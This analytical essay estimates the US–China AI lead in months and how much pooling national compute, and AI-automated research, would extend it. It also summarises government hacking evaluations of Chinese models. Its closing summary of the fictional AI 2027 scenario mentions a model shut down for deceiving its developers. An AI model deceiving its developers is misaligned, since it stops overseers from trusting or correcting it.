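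Forecasts like this can easily be wrong. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, would score about 161 on the ECI. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and predicted that a Chinese model would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Fable 5.1, it passed that level by early November, after only seven months.

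### Why a percentage can mislead

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. A small percentage gap can still mean a lead of several months, because the percentage depends on where a scale places its zero. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 3.2% below the best American model on the ECI and was about five months behind. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8.4% below the best American model, with 337 points against 368, and was three months behind. A 2.7% lead on the ECI would equal nearly four months, so the Stanford figure doesn't contradict the estimates in months.

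### Hacking ability

Large percentage gaps can also be misleading, as in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. One of their benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) adds that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of exploit. The best American models did so in about half of the tasks.

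The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes called the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

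These differences are large, but they amount to only a few months. In July, AISI estimated from its own tests of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3, using a version of the ECI built from hacking tests.

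By December, Moonshot had matched much of the burst of progress in spring 2026 that had given American models their wide margin over Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. AISI concluded that this gap had broadly held since July while both sides improved.

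### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model on each day, 2023–25 | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them private | About 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
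| AISI | Leading open-weight models, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 when the weights came out; 3.1 on 3 December |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Three simulated networks | About 4 at the model's release |

The estimated lead depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The two estimates by scaling01 are for the same model in the same month, yet one is more than three times the other. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, where Chinese models are strong, and scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 contained no hacking tests and little difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of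 very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than an American model that was seven months old.

Private tests usually show a larger gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on public ones, probably because developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Private tests are therefore a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, although there are fewer of them and outsiders can't check the questions.

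Many estimates compare open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two gaps are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American models are closed. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the gap from how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the gap is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months.

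The estimated gap also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap rose to six months. The difference in scores averaged eight points, which is nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress.

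Finally, companies don't release every model they have. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company never put it on general sale. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about equally capable, came out on 9 June. Counting only public releases would date that level of capability three and a half months too late. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could make the true gap about a month longer than the gap between public releases. Unreleased models matter to a government because a national project would presumably have access to them.

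Chinese companies may be close behind partly because they train on the outputs of American models. If so, losing access to those outputs could widen the gap.

### A lead in models and a lead in use

Some scholars doubt that a lead of a few months in the best model matters much, because a country benefits from a model only when people use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was responding to a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that a government could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years".

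Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which eventually affect most of the economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same path, the country that adopts it better over ten years or more will benefit most, and a five-month lead at the start will matter little. Ding also thinks China is weak at adoption. Chinese businesses, for instance, use cloud computing at half the American rate. On this view, China could match the best American models and still benefit less from them.

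Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations agrees that adoption matters more than having the best model but is less confident that adoption favours the United States. Chinese models are cheap and open, and users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, download them more often than American ones. Many users, especially in poorer countries, want an affordable model that is good enough.

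How much a country can use its models also depends on chips, and the United States has far more of them than China. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of copies.

A reader of Ding's article replied that it doesn't take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself and advance very quickly. Past technologies could not help people adopt them, but an advanced AI system might do much of that work. Ding accepts that AI may be different but points to an experiment at OpenAI where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work. Ding expects such changes to take far longer across an army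 or an economy.

How much a short lead matters probably depends on the use. Ding's history is most persuasive for logistics, weapons and ordinary business, where organisations must change how they work. Hacking requires much less change. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), selected organisations with early access to the company's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, so a lead of that length was enough to be useful. A lead can also help quickly in AI research, because a developer can start using its own new model before anyone outside the company has seen it.

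## How many months would pooling add?

If pooling gave an American project 4.5 times the compute of the country's largest developer, the project would have an amount of compute that the developer would otherwise take 13 months to reach. The project's best model would be only about six months ahead, because AI companies also improve their methods and so need less compute to reach a given level. If the project could use only half of the pooled chips, its model would be about three months ahead. These leads would be shorter if AI progress has sped up as much as some evidence from 2026 suggests.

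### Converting compute into months

Suppose that a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year. If it has an amount C today, it will have C × g^t after t years. A pooled project has C × m today, where m is the pooling multiplier times the usable fraction. The developer would reach that amount on its own when g^t = m. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t = ln(m) / ln(g), and multiplying by 12 turns years into months:

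months gained = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

Because the gain depends on the logarithm of m, every doubling of m adds the same number of months, which is six if compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, losing half of the pooled chips reduces the gain by six months, no matter how many chips were pooled. The gain disappears when m falls to 1. With a pooling multiplier of 4.5, that happens if the project can use only 22% of the chips.

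The formula reproduces Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling alone would move AI scaling forward by about a year. In a note to their July 2025 article, they say that pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5. They assume that the largest training run would keep its present share of the project's compute, and so grow by the same factor. They don't show how they convert that factor into a year. But if compute grows fourfold a year, as in their baseline trend, a 4-fold increase equals 12 months of growth and a 5-fold increase equals 14. The midpoint of 4.5 gives 13 months, or 7 months if the project can use only half the chips.

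### Counting better methods

The 13-month figure excludes algorithmic progress, which would let the developer match the pooled project's model sooner. Working out how much sooner requires setting g to the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better methods).

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth each year. If compute also grows fourfold each year, effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold, and the formula gives 5.7 months. In that time the developer's compute would grow 1.9-fold and its methods would become 2.3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 4.5. If methods improve only threefold a year, the formula gives 7.3 months.

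### How fast compute and methods improve

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. OpenAI's total compute has grown about as fast.

Spending figures for 2026 point to similar growth. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because AI chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, their compute may be growing about fivefold and fourfold, respectively.

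The exact growth rate of compute matters less once algorithmic progress is included. On compute alone, a multiplier of 4.5 adds 16 months if compute grows threefold a year and 11 months if it grows fivefold. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, it adds 6.2 and 5.3 months.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the statistical method behind the ECI. They model a system's capability as

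capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had built with the same methods and data. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same improvement from compute alone would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, times as much.

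The first Llama models imply fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from no progress to a 50-fold gain a year. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the best scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Earlier studies had mostly found slower progress, often around threefold a year.

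Despite this enormous range, the estimate in months is still usable. With a multiplier of 4.5 and compute growing fourfold a year, pooling adds 13 months if there is no algorithmic progress, 5 months if algorithmic progress is ninefold a year, and 3.4 months if it is 50-fold.

The paper's figures also allow a more direct calculation. Multiplying compute by 4.5 raises capability by 0.168 × ln(4.5), or 0.25 units, a little under half the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so a gain of 0.25 units equals 5.5 months of progress. This calculation doesn't require separate estimates of how fast compute and methods are improving, but it still depends on k. The values of k from the three Llama families give a range of 4 to 6.5 months.

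Another shortcut is to multiply the 13 months by the share of AI progress that comes from growing compute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to better methods. If compute accounted for the rest, pooling would add between 2.6 and 5.2 months. The essay also attributes some progress to spending on data, so its assumptions would give slightly lower figures.

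The table applies the formula to Berg and Ho's multiplier and to the multipliers calculated earlier for the end of 2025 (5 to 7) and the end of 2026 (3 to 4), using the middle of each range. All the calculations use fourfold annual growth in compute.

| Pooling multiplier | Usable fraction | Months, compute alone | Months, with 3× algorithmic progress | Months, with 6× algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
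| 4.5 (Berg and Ho) | All | 13.0 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| 4.5 | Half | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 6 (end of 2025) | All | 15.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| 6 | Half | 9.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 3.5 (end of 2026) | All | 10.8 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 3.5 | Half | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

These figures compare the pooled project with what the same American developer would have achieved alone. The lead over China also depends on how fast Chinese developers could make up the difference. If the compute that Chinese companies own grows 2.2-fold a year, roughly its recent pace, and their methods improve sixfold a year, China would need seven months, rather than 5.7, to match the gain from a multiplier of 4.5.

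The formula may also understate the gain, because it treats compute and methods as independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a design called "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model processes each word, saves 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. A pooled project would then get more out of today's methods than a smaller developer could. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out this effect, which they didn't have enough data to test.

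### If progress has sped up

A fixed gain in capability is worth fewer months when AI advances faster. The rate of 0.55 units a year is an average over a period in which progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues put the later rate at 0.69 units a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 4.5 is worth 4.4 months instead of 5.5.

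AI development may have accelerated again since then. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the results as evidence that AI itself has at least doubled the pace. If the whole frontier now moves at twice 0.69 units a year, full pooling would add only about two months.

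In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist disagrees about what happened, arguing that each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale training for reasoning later, in which case the frontier as a whole would not have doubled its pace a second time.

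The most recent scores suggest that AI progress has really accelerated. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later. That is nearly 28 points a year, twice the trend since 2024. But five months is a short period, and the top score has always risen in jumps.

Data on pretraining show a much bigger change. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its success by the loss, which falls as predictions improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. But growth in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much, so the faster fall in loss is of little help in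 estimating how many months pooling would add.

The fall in loss may also have a more ordinary explanation. gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused compute within a few months. If that is right, OpenAI's progress will slow again once it has caught up.

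### Testing the formula on the existing gap

The United States already has far more compute than China, so the formula should predict the present gap between their models. Scott Alexander attempts a similar conversion in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and equates this with a lead of one to two years, or half to one "generation" of models, where one generation is a step like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

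Alexander doesn't explain how he got these figures. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so half to one generation would be about 14 to 29 months, which roughly matches his range. But on Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold increase in compute covers only 37% of the gap between the two models.

The formula gives 20 months for a tenfold advantage if only compute grows. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, that falls to about 9 months, and if they improve threefold, to 11. Alexander's upper figure of two years would require effective compute to grow 3.2-fold a year, which is slower than compute alone grows. His lower figure of one year would require tenfold growth, with algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year.

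The measured gap is about 5 months, and it averaged 7 between 2023 and 2025. Both figures are much closer to the 9 months than to the 20, which supports using effective compute. But the support is weak because the estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain. Across their full range, the formula gives anything from 5 to 20 months for a tenfold advantage, so it would have fitted almost any gap researchers were likely to find.

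The tenfold figure is also questionable. It compares countries, but companies build the models. The earlier estimates of compute located in each country also give a ratio closer to seven. If the illustrative figures for the largest Chinese developer are right, OpenAI has 3.5 to 9 times as much compute. With sixfold algorithmic progress, this implies a gap of about five to eight months, which is almost exactly what researchers have measured.

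Even so, the match could be a coincidence. The formula treats both countries' methods as equally good at any given time. The real gap should be longer than the formula predicts if Chinese developers' own methods are worse, and shorter if they save work by copying American models. These two errors could cancel out.

Comparisons between individual companies suggest this is a real danger. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.6 times as much compute as xAI, which should have put xAI three to four months behind. Grok 4.5, which xAI released on 8 July 2026, scored 153.9 on Epoch AI's index. The first record-setting model to score higher had come out seven months earlier.

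Meta had more compute than xAI, but its Muse Spark 1.1, released a day after Grok 4.5, scored only 154.3. A week later China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, although Moonshot probably had far fewer chips than either Meta or xAI. Anthropic overtook OpenAI at the top of the index in June, even though it had about a third less compute at the end of 2025. Skill and strategy can evidently outweigh a compute gap as large as the one pooling would create.

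This makes the choice of developer important for pooling. The formula estimates what happens when a developer keeps its methods and receives more chips. If a government gave the country's chips to a weaker team, it could lose more months than the chips added.

### A step up, not a faster trend

Pooling increases a project's compute once but doesn't make it grow faster afterward, because the government cannot pool the same chips again. A project that gains six months from pooling in its first year doesn't gain another six in its second.

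The extra chips would also take time to affect models. The largest training runs usually last three to four months, according to the outside estimates that gw cites. A developer would need that time in any case, so it doesn't reduce the gain by itself. But Berg and Ho warn that much larger runs first require scaling experiments and trial runs, some of which have to be done in sequence. They suggest this is partly why training GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human effort than expected. Any extra delay from this preparation would shorten the lead by the same amount.

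The step may also shrink over time. Once a project has all of a country's compute, its compute can grow only as fast as the national total, whereas a single developer can grow faster by taking a larger share. Suppose the national total grows 2.6-fold a year and the largest developer's compute would have grown fourfold a year without pooling. A multiplier of 4.5 would then fall to 2.9 after one year and 1.9 after two. With sixfold algorithmic progress a year, the gain would drop from 5.7 months to 4.1 and then to 2.4. After three and a half years, the developer would have had all of the country's compute even without pooling.

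In practice its growth would probably slow before then. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. A slowdown would preserve more of the advantage from pooling, since a developer working alone would need longer to catch up.

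### Frontier models from small training runs

Estimates like Berg and Ho's measure progress by the size of the largest training run. They calculated that a national project with heavy public spending could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the largest run when they made the estimate, xAI's training of Grok 3. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed information suggesting that run size is a poor measure of capability.

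In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. The figure includes both pretraining and later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

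xAI used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which scored 139 on the ECI in April 2025. The Claude models that Anthropic released between February and July 2026 all scored above 150, and most of them took less than a quarter as much compute. An analyst who ranked these models by the size of their training runs would have put Grok 3 ahead of most of them.

Pretraining loss has a similar weakness. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Radar Digital notes that these comparisons are imperfect because the two companies measure loss on different data and the capability tests used different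 settings.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 33,000 H100-equivalents for four months. Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so such a run would take less than 3% of its compute. The company could have made these runs many times larger without government help. One likely reason it didn't is that larger models cost more to run for customers. A national project with fewer users might accept that cost and train a much larger model, but it might not need to pool the country's chips to do so.

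Kaplan's disclosure most weakens the estimate of 13 months, which counts compute alone. It has less effect on the direct calculation of 5.5 months, which relies on the measured pace of the frontier and on Llama models whose training compute Meta has published. The sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress is less secure than that calculation because it depends on estimates of how much compute frontier models used. If those compute estimates are too high, methods have improved faster than sixfold a year, and the formula gives fewer months.

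The disclosure may not apply to the very best models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have used about three times that. Other companies may also need larger runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, but has no access to their figures.

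McCandlish also stressed that compute remains important for AI research. Developers use far more compute to test ideas than to train the models they release, and those tests produce the better methods that made Anthropic's small training runs possible. The formula holds the pace of algorithmic progress fixed, so it leaves out anything a pooled project might gain by running more experiments.

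## Would pooled compute also speed up research?

Pooled compute would probably speed up research, but by less than a first calculation suggests. With 4.5 times the compute, a pooled project could test more ideas and so improve its methods faster, which might add three or four months to the lead within a year. The gain would then level off as good ideas became harder to find, unless AI systems were doing enough of the research to drive their own improvement.

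### From more experiments to faster progress

The six months estimated earlier come from running today's methods on more chips, a gain that a project gets only once. Faster research could keep adding to it. A simple estimate assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with compute raised to some power α:

pace with pooling / pace without pooling = m^α

As before, pooling multiplies the developer's compute by m, and it multiplies the pace of research by m^α. If α is 0, extra chips don't speed up research at all, while if α is 1, doubling the chips doubles the pace. With m = 4.5 and α = 0.5, research goes √4.5, or 2.1, times as fast.

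Suppose methods would otherwise become six times as efficient over a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. At 2.1 times the pace, they would become about 45 times as efficient, which is 7.5 times the efficiency they would otherwise have reached. Effective compute normally grows 24-fold a year, so the extra progress equals 12 × ln(7.5) / ln(24), or 7.6 months. Adding this to the original 5.7 months gives a lead of a little over 13 months after one year.

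The answer depends heavily on α:

| α | Pace of research if all pooled chips are usable | Months added in the first year, all chips usable | Months added in the first year, half usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 times | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4.5 times | 23.7 | 8.5 |

A project could also stop serving customers and use those chips for research. Serving customers took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so this could give the project nine times the research compute instead of 4.5 times. At α = 0.5, nine times the compute would triple the pace of research.

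### Diminishing returns

The table assumes that research never gets harder. Economists usually assume that it does, because people find the easy improvements first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on a standard model of this kind. A simple version is:

growth rate of A = θ × R / A^β

A is the efficiency of the methods, R is research effort (people, experiments and AI systems doing research), θ is a constant, and β sets how quickly research gets harder as methods improve. If pooling raises R, A grows faster at first. But as A rises, further improvements become harder to find, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. The project still has better methods than it would have had without pooling, but its lead stops growing.

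How much better methods eventually become depends on 1/β, the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of methods' efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise be. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, the return is ln(6) / ln(3), or 1.6. That is within the 1.2 to 1.9 range that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports for three subfields of AI research.

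With a return of 1.6 and α = 0.5, faster research adds 3.4 months in the first year instead of 7.6, and never more than 4.6. With threefold progress and a return of 1, it adds 2.7 months in the first year and at most 3.6.

Given the growth rates used earlier, the project's advantage in chips would also shrink over time. If we include both this and diminishing returns, the lead from pooling rises from 5.7 months to about seven months during the first year, then falls to about five by the end of the second.

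### Chips or researchers?

Developers' budgets give a rough idea of α, the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. A company that spends its money where it helps most will keep buying chips until another dollar of compute adds as much to research effort as another dollar of salaries. Cunningham and colleagues show that α then equals compute's share of research spending.

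Anthropic expected to spend $9.7 billion in 2025, according to projections compiled by Epoch AI, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Research and training compute was therefore 59% of the $7 billion not spent on serving customers. Its share of the research budget alone must have been higher, because the $7 billion also covered things like sales. In an older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves up to two thirds for compute. These figures suggest an α of 0.6 or 0.7. The true value is probably lower, because teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so 0.5 is a reasonable middle figure.

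However, budget shares are a guide only to small changes. A project that suddenly had 4.5 times the chips but the same staff might run out of good ideas to test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well compute can replace researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be good substitutes.

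Economists measure how easily compute can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of researchers with more compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two holds research back. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58 in their basic model. Their second model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, since a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. The estimate then falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs people and large experiments in fixed proportions.

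The two estimates give very different results for pooling. If compute and researchers each account for half of research spending, 4.5 times the chips would raise research effort 2.5-fold under the first estimate. Under the second, the extra chips would add nothing unless the project also added researchers. And if it made its training runs 4.5 times larger, it could run no more large experiments than before.

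The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff counts include people who don't do research. Based on a news report about OpenAI, they also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Later figures from Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times its training compute. Whitfill and Wu's results would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant. If it changed over the years, both estimates could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

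Smaller developers' spending suggests that experiments are at least hard to do without. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from richer companies' methods, but Epoch AI points out that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Denain and Wu include the cost of producing artificial training data and unreleased models in this spending, so not all of it goes to testing new methods.

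### Methods that work best at large scale

More compute also allows larger experiments, and some methods show their value only in large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Together, the innovations they tested made training only about eight times as efficient.

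Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a design common before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it, at increasing sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth for a harder one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

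A developer with few chips might therefore reject a method that looks mediocre in small tests but would work very well at full size. A pooled project could test the method at full size. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from larger training runs. In that case, pooling would help more at the start, when the project first trains a larger model, and less through the research that follows.

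The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study also stops before the reasoning models of 2024. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern could also arise because developers expected more compute each year and so looked for methods that would use it. If they had expected less, they might have found more methods suited to small runs. Anthropic's small training runs in 2026 show that methods can advance quickly without the largest possible runs.

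### When AI does the research

A shortage of researchers would matter less if AI systems could do their work. These systems need chips too, so pooled compute could run both the AI researchers and their experiments. A project with better AI could also use it to develop the next model sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay quoted by Whitfill and Wu that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way.

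In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback sustains itself, speeding up progress without any added people or chips, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. This figure comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported that AI made them four times as productive, a gain compounded over the roughly 16 points the company's models had added since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero.

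At 9%, each improvement in methods leads to another about 0.6 times as large, so together they add up to 2.5 times the original improvement. AI researchers could therefore greatly enlarge the gain from pooling, but it would still level off. At 15%, the later improvements would no longer shrink.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity. If AI only doubled their productivity, the figure is about 4% a point and the total is 1.4 times the original improvement. But the effect appears to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

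A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold automated research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another model of automated research, leaves this possibility out, so it is little use for estimating how much extra chips would help. If millions of AI researchers were waiting to run experiments, the pace of research would depend almost entirely on how many experiments the project had enough compute to run. That would push α towards 1 and make pooling much more valuable than it is today.

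### *AI 2027*'s pooling plan

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a fictional story in which this happens, using estimates of research speed that they describe as highly uncertain. In March 2027, an invented American company, OpenBrain, has AI programmers equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Since algorithms account for about half of progress in the story, the overall speed of progress doubles. By September, 300,000 AI researchers, each better than any human and thinking 50 times as fast, speed up algorithmic progress 50-fold. A shortage of compute for experiments prevents a larger gain.

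In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent, the Chinese national project, has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind and does research at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. The White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to transfer other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, 2.5 times its current level. American companies have 70% in total, but the 20% that OpenBrain wouldn't receive is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

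In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing without the extra chips, and its lead grows from two months to three by November. In the other, OpenBrain shuts down its best model for deceiving its developers and loses its lead. The president then carries out the pooling plan, and OpenBrain slowly moves ahead again. By February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold at DeepCent, which has a fifth as much compute.

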